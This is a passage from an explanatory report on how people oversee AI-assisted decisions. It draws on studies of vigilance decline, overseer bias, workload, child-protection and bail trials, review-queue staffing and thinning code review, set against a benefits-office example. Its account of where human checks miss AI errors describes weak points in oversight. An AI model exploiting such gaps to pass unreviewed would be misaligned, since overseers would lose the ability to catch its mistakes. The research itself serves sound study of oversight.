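The evidence that detection declines over a work session is more mixed. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which detection fell by 15 per cent during 30 minutes of a monotonous task. Such findings led to rules that limit continuous work in airport baggage screening and some medical screening.

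Taylor-Phillips and colleagues looked for the same decline in real breast screening and did not find it. They used the records of 360 experts who examined mammograms from 1.07 million women in England. The share of cancers that the experts detected did not change over as many as 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most experts over two hours. Meanwhile, their time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7 to 3.2 per cent. Since cancer detection held steady, fewer healthy women had unnecessary tests.

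Unlike Mackworth's observers, these experts set their own pace and chose when to rest. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women did find that cancer detection fell slightly, by about 5 per cent over the first 100 cases, but its design could not exclude other causes, such as radiologists putting difficult cases aside for later. A 2025 review, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, also reports that the decline does not always appear and depends on the demands of the task.

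A benefits official who opens one file after another works more like a mammogram reader than like Mackworth's observers, who watched a clock hand, although the daily quota takes away some of the official's control over the pace. An official who watches a stream of payments is much more like those observers. The office can check whether its own staff catch fewer errors as the day goes on by planting errors of similar difficulty evenly through the day and comparing the share caught in early and late files.

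### Overseers who add bias of their own

Overseers can also make outcomes less fair. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested this with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had done well.

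One group decided without AI, another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate. The professionals still followed the generic AI as often as the fair one.

The professionals did not follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Even so, the AI changed which gender they favoured. Professionals without AI favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no gender bias, and those with the generic AI favoured men, so their checking did not remove the generic AI's bias. The fair AI did not reduce bias over nationality. The professionals' stated preferences for certain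 kinds of applicant influenced their choices about equally strongly with the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI.

The payment scheme may partly explain why participants accepted discriminatory advice, since most would have earned more by following either AI every time. Employers create similar pressures, and in follow-up interviews participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Because no single choice in the experiment was plainly wrong, Gaudeul and colleagues could detect bias only across many decisions. The benefits office would face the same difficulty. It could invent many files, send copies of each to different officials with only the applicant's nationality changed, and compare the decisions.

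The source of a recommendation can also affect which errors overseers miss. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to mark a student's exercise. Each teacher was shown which of the five answers were correct, along with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 that was randomly attributed to a colleague or to an AI system. Some teachers saw an exercise that deserved an 8, so the suggestion was too harsh, and others saw one that deserved a 2, so it was too lenient.

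When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave marks that were 1.4 points from the fair mark on average. The AI label increased that distance by 0.3 points, or 22 per cent. The label made no clear difference for lenient suggestions. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of similar size, but an analysis of all the teachers together also found that the label had a larger effect when the suggestion was harsh. Officials in a benefits office might similarly correct the AI less readily when its mistake hurts the applicant, so seeded errors should include both wrongly flagged and wrongly cleared claims.

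Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers deferred to harsh AI marks because they saw the AI as competent. The evidence for this is weak. Teachers rated the grader only after giving their own mark, and on average they rated the human colleague as more able, even when the mark was harsh. The 1.4-point gap is at least as striking as the effect of the label. Teachers had the right answer practically in front of them but corrected only part of a three-point error, whether it was attributed to the AI or to a colleague. Some may have had other reasons for their marks, since teachers commented that they consider illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances.

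### From the laboratory to the office

Laboratory tests can overestimate or underestimate how well overseers perform. The mammogram readers caught far more cancers in the laboratory than in the clinic, whereas experiments on time on task suggested worse performance than the English screening experts showed. The grading experiment could err in either direction. It took about seven minutes, affected no real student and removed most of the uncertainty from marking. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue might make teachers rely more on the AI or more on their own judgement.

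The same caution applies to a test with 1,053 paid testers and to an experiment with military cadets. Such experiments are good at isolating a cause, because researchers can change one label and keep everything else the same. But they are a poor guide to the hit rate in a particular office, which depends on how rare the errors are, how long an override takes and whether anyone learns how a case turned out. The benefits office could compare two versions of its screen in a laboratory session, then seed errors into live work with the better one. If officials catch 80 per cent in the session and 50 per cent at their desks, the 50 per cent is the figure to use when deciding whether to keep the review step.

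## What research on human-AI teams has found about workload and results

A benefits office that is still deciding whether to buy a ranking tool cannot yet measure how its own staff work with it, but it can draw on research on human-AI teaming, which studies how people and AI systems perform when they share a task. Researchers have mostly measured workload in hospitals and results in child protection and the courts, so the evidence on workload and the evidence on results come from different people doing different jobs.

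### Lighter notes, heavier alerts

*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies covering 2,885 professionals in seven countries. Thirteen were about AI that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note, like the emergency-department system described earlier. Three were about AI that helps read medical images, and three were about decision support, such as alerts and treatment advice. The other two tested a tool that drafts replies to patients' messages and an app meant to reduce burnout among nurses.

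Only the note-taking studies were similar enough to pool. On the NASA-TLX scales, temporal demand fell by 1.46 standard deviations and effort by 1.29, which are very large changes. Mental demand also fell by 1.29 on average, but the two studies behind that figure disagreed too much to rule out no change at all. Gong and colleagues graded their certainty with GRADE, a system widely used in medicine that runs from high to very low:

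| Type of AI and outcome | Studies | Finding | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note-taking: effort | 2 | Lower | Moderate |
| Note-taking: temporal demand | 2 | Lower | Low |
| Note-taking: mental demand | 2 | Unclear | Very low |
| Note-taking: burnout | 3 | Lower | Low |
| Imaging: workload | 3 | Mixed | Very low |
| Decision support: workload | 3 | Mixed | Very low |

The results are mixed and include some clear increases in workload or time. After a children's emergency department introduced an AI that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, the average NASA-TLX score of its staff rose from 43 to 57. Radiologists who used AI to examine prostate scans reported about the same workload as before, but their time per case rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes. In a simulation, clinicians rated decisions about massive blood transfusions as less demanding with a decision-support tool (57.1)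 than with paper guidance (64.5).

### How far to trust the health-care averages

The 95 per cent confidence interval for temporal demand runs from a fall of 2.81 standard deviations to a fall of 0.11, so the effect could be enormous or trivial. The usual method would have given a much narrower interval, from 1.67 to 1.25. Gong and colleagues used a more cautious method that accounts for how little two studies can show about variation between hospitals. With two studies, it multiplies the standard error by 12.71 instead of 1.96, which makes the interval about six and a half times as wide. For burnout, where they had three studies, they also estimated the range of effects that might occur in a new hospital, which included both a large fall and a large rise in the odds of burnout.

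The studies also had design weaknesses that a narrower interval would not fix. Both studies behind the NASA-TLX averages compared clinicians before and after they received the tool, without a control group. Most participants in the note-taking studies were volunteers and early adopters, who probably already liked the idea. Most of the studies tested one of two commercial products, most follow-ups lasted 8 to 12 weeks, and one health system was an investor in the company whose tool it tested. Gong and colleagues judged nine of the 13 note-taking studies to be at serious or critical risk of bias. In their abstract, they rate the certainty of lower workload as "moderate", but their detailed ratings give that grade only to effort.

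They also put the typical improvement at 14 to 40 points out of 100. That range is not a suitable target for an office because the studies used different scales. One of them reported a fall from 221 to 118, which is impossible on a 100-point scale.

The best evidence comes from a trial that randomly gave 238 physicians one of two note-taking tools or neither. Physicians with either tool reported a lower task load, but only one tool measurably cut the time they spent on documentation, by 9.5 per cent. Drafting a note may be more tiring than the time it takes would suggest. The physicians also knew whether they had a tool, so they may have reported a lower load partly because they expected one.

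None of the 21 studies used a validated scale to measure what Gong and colleagues call verification burden, the effort of checking AI output against one's own judgement. A total workload score cannot replace such a scale, because a lower score could result from good drafts or from light checking, as with the emergency-department system. The two randomised trials of note-taking tools did not measure the accuracy of the notes, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations either. Until a validated scale exists, evaluators could ask people to rate the effort of producing the work and the effort of checking it separately.

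### No difference in the trauma room

While treating severely injured patients, doctors at a German trauma centre tried a tablet that turned treatment guidelines into prompts. *Clinical evaluation of a computer-assisted decision support and documentation system* (Bruckelt, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) reports an average raw NASA-TLX workload score of 35.0 in 30 cases with the tablet and 34.7 in 10 cases without it. The cases were real emergencies and were not randomly assigned to the two groups. With so few cases, the results are compatible with the tablet raising or lowering workload by about 11 points. The doctors also still had to fill in the usual paper form after using the tablet, so it did not save them that work.

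The tablet did seem to affect care. An observer recorded 74 prompts for actions that the team had not yet taken or had decided against. The team acted on 37 per cent of them, taking steps it might otherwise have missed, such as placing a second intravenous line. It neither discussed nor acted on 47 per cent. The remaining 16 per cent were unsuitable, such as advice to immobilise the neck of a patient with no sign of a neck injury. The intensive-care displays mentioned earlier showed a similar pattern.

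### A survey of tired workers

Outside health care, the most widely reported figures come from a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies, described in *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* by Bedard, Kropp and colleagues. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight, such as reading and interpreting text from a language model, reported 14 per cent more mental effort, 12 per cent more mental fatigue and 19 per cent more information overload. Respondents also reported higher productivity with up to three AI tools and much lower productivity with four or more.

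A survey taken at one point in time cannot show that oversight caused the fatigue. Demanding jobs may involve more AI output to check and also tire people for other reasons. Because the same person reported both the fatigue and the amount of checking, someone already exhausted may also have remembered the checking as heavier than it was. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to give similar workers different amounts of AI output to check, preferably at random, and compare their fatigue later.

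The authors are consultants, and BCG advises companies on introducing AI. Bedard, a partner at the firm, recommended redesigning roles and training staff, both services that consultancies sell. The figures may still be right, and the findings on sepsis alerts are consistent with them, but an office should not use the 14 per cent figure to plan its staffing.

### Easier routine, harder recovery

A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation helps people with routine work and reduces their workload, but makes them worse at taking over when the automation fails. One cause is loss of skill. Another, described by Gong and colleagues, is the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who monitor an automated system lose track of the situation and become less able to detect the system's errors.

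The benefits office could automate its work to different degrees. Software might only collect each applicant's payslips, might also rank the files, or might pay every claim that an official does not stop. Each step saves the official more effort on a normal day. If the software starts reading last year's wages as this year's, an official who works through payslips all day will probably notice within a few files. An official who has only watched payments go out for two months has to discover the fault, work out which claims it affects and calculate the correct amounts by hand while the queue grows.

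Monthly workload ratings would mostly miss this, because nearly all of them describe days when the software worked. The office could simulate a failure by switching off the ranking for a morning and giving officials files from invented claimants. It could then compare their time and mistakes with those of colleagues who still work without the tool.

A weaker system may keep people more involved. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua found that recruiters who worked with low-quality AI learned to interact with it better and improved their performance. This effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters. Dell'Acqua concludes that the best joint performance may sometimes require lower-quality AI. A benefits office could hardly justify buying a worse tool on purpose, since the extra errors would harm applicants.

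### When the pair does better than either alone

Many organisations hope for synergy, the highest of the three levels of ambition described in the first section, but a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found none on average. People with AI did better than people without it, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. All of the experiments predate the current generation of AI, so the average is mostly of historical interest.

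The findings about when human-AI teams succeed may be less dated. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) cites Vaccaro's work as suggesting that synergy is more likely when people know more about the task than the algorithm does and know where their advantage lies. The paper's own study is a rare test of such a case with real decisions.

Researchers ran a randomised trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random half of families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years. An algorithm calculated the score from past records, without any information about the new allegation. Workers could ignore the score, but their notes show that they looked at it in at least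 73 per cent of the decisions where it was available.

Grimon and Mills then followed 4,681 children through statewide hospital records, which gave them a measure of harm that did not depend on the workers' judgements. They combined six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate maltreatment into one index. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams had access to the score, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.046). Admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower, although that estimate is less certain (*p* = 0.068).

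The teams seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. They did not investigate more families overall or investigate high-scoring children more often. Children they decided not to investigate later came to less harm than children the control group decided not to investigate, and investigators found injuries more often when they visited. The teams also mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family somewhat more often in their notes when the score was available. Almost all of the benefit was in complicated cases, such as those where the team expressed uncertainty in its notes or discussed the case for at least 15 minutes.

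Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers some of the effort of piecing together a family's history and left them more attention for the new allegation. This explanation fits the results, but they did not measure workload, and discussions were no shorter on average. If it is right, the teams used the saved effort to think harder about the case, and discussion times and workload scores might not show that.

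Grimon and Mills chose the six hospital outcomes in advance, but not the index that combined them, and the result for that index only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. The numbers of repeat reports and removals from home did not clearly change. The tool's main developer also co-leads the research programme that the trial belongs to. Despite these limitations, randomisation and independent hospital records make the trial much stronger evidence than a before-and-after survey.

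The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because state law would not have allowed it. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. Where workers had investigated a child and the algorithm would not have, they assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that the child would have been just as well off without the visit. Under realistic assumptions, workers who had the score still did slightly better than the algorithm alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The abstract's statement that workers with the algorithm would outperform automation is therefore too strong. The algorithm was also a fairly weak comparison, since its data did not include the allegation that each team was discussing.

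### Why caseworkers seldom changed their decisions

Another Colorado county, Douglas County, introduced a similar score and allowed researchers to record its meetings. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 meetings that covered 207 reports, some of which went to teams with access to the score. Teams spent about 12 minutes on each report. On average, they spent three minutes looking up the family's history, four and a half going through the new report, and just under three on their first discussion. Teams with access to the score looked at it only after that discussion.

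The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of the score. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, then saw a score of 16 and looked again at cuts that nobody could explain with certainty. In the other, a score of 20 made a worker uncomfortable about dropping a report of sexual abuse on the grounds that the child already had an open case.

Otherwise, the workers' response depended on what the score was and whether they agreed with it. They welcomed scores that confirmed their decision and never questioned them. They found mid-range scores useless because they had to decide whether or not to investigate. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score contradicted their decision, they looked for faults in the algorithm. They argued that it gave too much weight to old history or to particular factors such as alcohol, and that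 it did not account for circumstances such as a counsellor already helping the parents.

Some of these objections were sound, because the score did leave out the current report. Others were guesses by workers who had three hours of training but little explanation of how the score worked. Some assumed that it used parents' criminal records, which it did not. Workers also applied their objections inconsistently, since the same gaps in the data affected the scores they agreed with.

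Eiermann and colleagues conclude that this habit of explaining scores away limits what such tools can achieve. But in the Colorado trial, children came to less harm even though decisions did not follow the scores there either. A score may change what a team discusses without reversing its stated decision, and a count of reversals would miss that effect.

The timing of the score may also have mattered. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, a worker read out the score after the allegation and before the team deliberated. In Douglas County, the team saw it after deciding, so accepting a score that conflicted with the decision meant admitting a mistake in front of colleagues. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the counties differed in other ways. The Douglas County recordings also date from soon after the tool's introduction, and workers knew that researchers were watching.

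### What judges do with recommendations

Judges who set bail in the United States often receive an algorithm's recommendation, which they are free to override. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers randomly chose whether the judge saw the recommendation. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 24.5 per cent of cases when the judge saw it, and in 30.1 per cent when the judge did not. The advice therefore shifted roughly one decision in 18. Judges agreed with the algorithm almost 70 per cent of the time without seeing its advice, so most of the 75.5 per cent agreement when they did see it was not due to reliance.

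Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. The algorithm alone tended to do worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. Most of the judge's overrides were more lenient than the recommendation. But *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites evidence from several other US jurisdictions that judges frequently override release recommendations and detain people instead.

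The quality of overrides varies greatly between judges. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied a large mid-Atlantic city. They compared the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again with the share expected if the algorithm had released the same number of people. Courts never learn what detained defendants would have done if released, so the researchers estimated this using the roughly random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges.

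When the judges overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of them did worse than it would have done, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than chance. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. Both groups overrode it about equally often and for similar kinds of defendant, so override rates would not have shown which judges did so well. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing an unrelated case in which a released defendant had committed a serious violent offence.

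These differences are suggestive at best, since the sample had only 62 judges and the better tenth is about six people. The finding that most judges lost accuracy by overriding the algorithm is compatible with the result from Dane County. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted the algorithm's severity against it, whereas Angelova and colleagues compared the judges and the algorithm at the same release rate, which removes any difference in severity. The two places also used different tools.

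| Study | People with AI, compared with people alone | People with AI, compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills, child protection | Less harm to children | Slightly better, possibly by chance |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues, bail | No clear difference | Better on missed court dates and violent crime |
| Angelova and colleagues, bail | Not measured | 90% of judges worse, 10% better |

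Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed the wider literature on judges in *Man and Machine* (2026) and concluded that algorithmic advice has had modest effects at most. They saw little sign that judges rely on it too much. An exception is a natural experiment by Albright, in which lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient bail decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright suggests that a mistake has milder consequences for judges when they can point to a recommendation after a released defendant commits a crime.

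In the successful cases, people had information that the algorithm lacked. The child-protection teams knew about the current allegation, and the better judges seem to have drawn on relevant facts missing from the algorithm's data. Having extra information was not enough, since the weaker judges also had it but used it badly. Before an office lets officials override the software, it should be able to name the information they have that the software lacks. It should then check whether their overrides improve on the software's output.

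### Which tasks become lighter

No study has varied the features of a task one at a time to see which of them change the workload of checking AI. Gong and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis, that people who edit an AI's draft face different demands from people who must respond to its alerts. Comparing the tools in this section gives a somewhat fuller set of predictions:

| Feature | Relief is more likely when | Extra work is more likely when |
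|---|---|---|
| The person's old task | The AI takes over part of it | It remains, and the AI's output comes on top |
| Checking the output | The person already knows the facts | The person has to look for further evidence |
| Timing | The output is there when the person wants it | It interrupts other work |
| Freedom to ignore it | The person can pass over it | Each output requires an answer |

AI note-taking has most of the features in the middle column, because the clinician would otherwise have to write the note and has just taken part in the conversation it describes. A sepsis alert has most of the features in the last column, because it interrupts a clinician who still has to examine the patient.

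Software that finds the payslips and lines up their dates should reduce the benefits office's workload. If it saves three minutes on each of forty files a day and takes one minute per file to check, the official gains 80 minutes a day. A ranking adds a step, because the official still has to assess every file and must also compare each one with a score. It saves time only if officials spend less time on the low-ranked files. That may be sensible, but they will miss more of the errors in those files, and the office should decide how many missed errors it can tolerate before it counts the time saved.

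## Setting caseloads, staffing and training

Once an office knows how long a proper check takes, it can work out how many overseers it needs. The calculation has to go further than matching the hours of work to the hours on the rota.

### From cases to people

Suppose a larger benefits office receives 400 flagged cases a day and each takes six minutes to check, making 40 hours of review. After breaks, meetings and email, each overseer has about six hours a day for cases. Seven overseers could cover the work only by spending 95 per cent of that time (40 of 42 hours) on cases, a share called occupancy. At a more realistic occupancy of 80 per cent, each overseer contributes 4.8 hours a day, so the office needs nine people (40 ÷ 4.8 = 8.3).

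Those nine overseers have to be at their desks. If overseers also spend a tenth of their time on training and following up reports, the office needs ten. If 15 per cent of staff are ill or on leave on an average day, it has to employ eleven.

The result depends heavily on the figure of six minutes per case. At nine minutes, the first answer would be 13 people instead of nine. Current logs are a poor source for this figure because, if officials are already rushing, the office would set staffing levels for rushed checking. Timing officials on files where they opened every relevant document is better. For the official with forty files to review in a seven-hour day, the files alone brought occupancy to 100 per cent, without counting phone calls.

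### How waiting grows with occupancy

The simplest queue model has one overseer, who takes cases in order of arrival. Cases arrive at random, and most are quick to check while a few take much longer. The average wait before a check begins is then:

wait = time per case × occupancy ÷ (1 − occupancy)

| Occupancy | Average wait at six minutes per case |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6 minutes |
| 80% | 24 minutes |
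| 90% | 54 minutes |
| 95% | 114 minutes |
| 100% | Grows without limit |

The wait rises so steeply because an overseer who is idle for a quarter of an hour at ten o'clock cannot use that time for a rush at three. Sharing a queue shortens the wait a great deal. If nine overseers draw from the same queue, the model gives an average wait of about a minute and a half when they are busy 80 per cent of the time, and 11 minutes at 95 per cent. But three suspicious files from the same cleaning company may then go to three different overseers, none of whom sees the pattern.

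Waits in real queues are usually longer than the model predicts. Hard cases lengthen the wait even if the average time per case stays the same. If nine cases in ten take three minutes and the tenth takes 33, the average is still six minutes, but the wait for a single overseer at 80 per cent occupancy rises from 24 minutes to 39. Two three-minute interruptions an hour take up a tenth of the overseer's time and roughly double the wait. Bursts of cases also lengthen it. If the AI ranks everything overnight, all 400 cases are waiting at nine o'clock, and nine people need almost four and a half hours to clear them.

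The model's least realistic assumption is probably that overseers spend the same time on each case however long the queue is.

### What gives way when volume grows

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. Developers there submit each code change as a "pull request", which a colleague would normally review before it takes effect. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

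| Share of all pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

These shares cover all pull requests, about 90 per cent of which the company labelled as AI-written by the end. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The company measured success by the number of completed changes, which did not reflect any of this.

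The company did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, so the thinner review caused no obvious collapse in quality. He and colleagues claim no more than that, because their measures would miss defects that surface later. The study also covered only one company, with unlimited AI budgets, where volume probably grew faster than it would elsewhere.

Evidence from public software projects is mixed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents and found that 61 per cent had no recorded review and only 16 per cent had visible human participation. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of AI-written changes merged without review fell from over half to about 12 per cent by February 2026, close to the rate for human-written changes. That figure is an average across projects, so a few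 very busy ones cannot dominate it. These results suggest that review coverage does not have to decline.

Coverage is a poor measure of depth, however. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI research code, human comments per thousand lines had fallen by June 2026 to 36 per cent of their early-2024 rate for changes made with AI, and to 46 per cent for other changes. The fall in both suggests that reviewers were short of attention for everything. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 per cent fewer comments on specific lines. They may have learned which changes were safe, but they also took much longer to get to each review, which looks more like overload.

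AI can also move work from the writer to the reviewer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. He and colleagues found no extra rounds at their company, though AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer from the first human review to completion. Similarly, a caseworker who drafts a report with AI in five minutes may leave the team leader to discover that the dates are wrong. An office that counts only the caseworker's time will record this as time saved. It should time both people and make the caseworker check the facts before handing the draft over.

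### Choosing what to leave unreviewed

If the office has only seven overseers, they can check 336 of the 400 cases at 80 per cent occupancy. Someone has to decide what happens to the other 64, or the overseers will rush their checks to get through all 400.

| Option | What it offers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Review a random sample | A fair estimate of how often the AI is wrong | Most individual errors, and small clusters of them |
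| Review by risk | More errors found per hour | Errors in cases that look safe |
| Slow the AI | Enough time for every check | Harm to people who now wait longer |
| Hire | More capacity for checks and follow-up | The months before new staff are useful, and any fault in the procedure itself |
| Stop requiring review | Time for other safeguards, such as audits and appeals | Errors that only someone reading the file would catch |

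Suppose the AI is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, or eight a day, and the office reviews a random quarter. Six of the eight errors then go out unreviewed. The office can still estimate the AI's error rate quite accurately, since it checks 2,000 cases a month, but the chance that the sample includes all three cleaners' files is under 2 per cent.

Choosing cases to review by risk should catch more errors if the risk score is good. But if the same AI produces both the errors and the score, it may rate its worst mistakes as safe. A sensible compromise would be to review the 286 riskiest cases, plus 50 chosen at random from the other 114 to check for errors the score misses.

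Large cuts in checking can be safe when an organisation tests them properly. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening in which radiologists' reading workload was 44 per cent lower than with standard double reading. Cancer detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women, and cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common. Tracking those later cancers was essential because it showed what the readers had missed. A benefits office would need a similar check, such as a later audit of payments that nobody reviewed.

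If the law allows it, stopping review altogether is the right choice when tests show that overseers cause more harm than they prevent. Keeping a review that nobody has time to do is worse than stopping it, because managers and the public will believe that someone is checking.

### When overseers ration their overrides

An overseer who has enough time may still be able to make only a limited number of overrides. For example, a caseworker may be able to place only a few households in better housing, or may expect questions from a manager after the fifth override of the month. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model this limit as a budget of overrides that has to last for a fixed period.

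Suppose a caseworker has one override left and two decisions to make. In half of all cases an override brings no benefit, and in the other half it brings an average benefit of 10 points on a welfare scale. Saving the override for the second case is therefore worth 5 points on average, so the caseworker should use it on the first only if the benefit there is at least 5. With more cases and overrides the calculation is longer, but the caseworker should still override when the benefit now is at least the value of keeping the override for later. It makes sense to save overrides when a rare one could prevent a disaster, and to use them early when most would help about equally. Doubling every benefit would not change these decisions, because the value of waiting would double too.

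The researchers compared the model with records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households either in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. They had no AI tool, so the researchers inferred their usual rule from past placements and counted deviations from it as overrides. Caseworkers were less likely to send a household to a shelter against the usual rule when more people had left transitional housing in the previous week, and a typical increase in exits was associated with 19 per cent lower odds. The odds of any override were 24 per cent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. They were also higher in October, when the US federal budget year begins, than in November, December or June.

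This pattern fits rationing but does not prove it. Pokharel and colleagues point out that staffing and intake schedules could explain the timing. For example, households that have waited all weekend may be in a worse state by Monday and need exceptions more often. The link with free places is more persuasive, although almost any account of scarcity would predict it.

In the benefits office, a low override rate may reflect a limit on overrides rather than agreement with the AI. If managers question anyone who overrides more than ten times a month, an official who has reached nine by the 20th has a reason to accept a doubtful output. The office should drop such limits. It could also let officials mark outputs they would have overridden if they could, and compare those marks with the actual overrides.

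### Authority, breaks and blame

In *Rethinking the Loop* (2025), Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban argue that people who oversee AI in public benefits need dedicated posts, with time and support to analyse and overturn decisions. They note that agencies often adopt AI to become more efficient. An agency with that aim may be tempted to count the overseers' time as part of the saving. It should set aside hours for oversight before it calculates what the AI saves, and keep those hours when the queue grows.

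Reviewers need to keep their authority to overrule an AI even when an override turns out badly. Commenting on a colonoscopy study in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Allan Tucker said that experts may feel safer agreeing with an AI than defending a decision to overrule it. A hospital administrator who took part in the research for *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) said, "If I'm responsible when AI fails, I need veto power without retaliation."

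Managers can reduce this pressure by examining mistaken agreements as closely as mistaken overrides. Before blaming an official for either, they should check whether the file contained the evidence, how many other files the official had that day, and whether an override would have taken effect. If it would not have, the official could not have changed the result, and a reprimand would only discourage colleagues from speaking up.

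Breaks should suit the kind of work. Detection fell quickly in Mackworth's clock task, but not among breast-screening experts who set their own pace. Officials who watch a stream of payments therefore probably need short, fixed turns, while those who work through files may need only the freedom to stop when they choose. Neither finding is enough to set an exact timetable, so the office should try two schedules and compare how many seeded errors its staff catch under each.

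Rotating officials between checking the AI's output and ordinary casework would relieve the monotony and keep them in practice. But an official who leaves oversight on Wednesday may miss a pattern that only becomes clear on Friday, so whoever takes over needs a written list of unresolved suspicions.

### Training on known cases

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban say it is not yet clear what training for overseers should look like, and advise agencies to monitor whether theirs works. Practice on old files with known outcomes is a good place to start. The official decides whether to accept the AI's output, then immediately sees the correct answer and looks again at the document that established it. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, this kind of feedback taught people which AI assistant to follow.

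The files should include many correct outputs, because an official who practises on files where half the outputs are wrong may return to work too ready to overrule the AI. The office should hold back some files and use them to measure officials' hits and false alarms before and after training.

Known answers are less useful when values conflict, such as when deciding whether a looming eviction justifies paying before all the documents arrive. Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, tried a group reflection exercise with 13 company employees, 20 people at a research workshop and 15 students. Participants considered an AI application and wrote down recommendations. They took turns reading these aloud, without comment, while the others took notes. Each participant also picked out someone else's suggestion that seemed important. The company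 employees also worked in small groups to agree on a shortlist.

Those employees rated the exercise 4.8 out of 5 for usefulness, and their company used the results in developing an internal AI assistant. Only this pilot included a questionnaire, and the researchers ran the sessions themselves. They did not measure whether anyone became better at oversight. At the research workshop, they noticed that people tended to use stock phrases from AI ethics, perhaps because the imaginary university in the exercise had little to do with their own work. The method may help a benefits office agree on the kind of standard for hard cases that the university tutors lacked, but it does not replace practice in reading payslips.

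### Loss of skill

Overseers who rely on AI every day may lose the ability to judge cases without it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 doctors at four Polish colonoscopy centres. According to Sánchez, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the centres introduced AI. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they carried out without AI.

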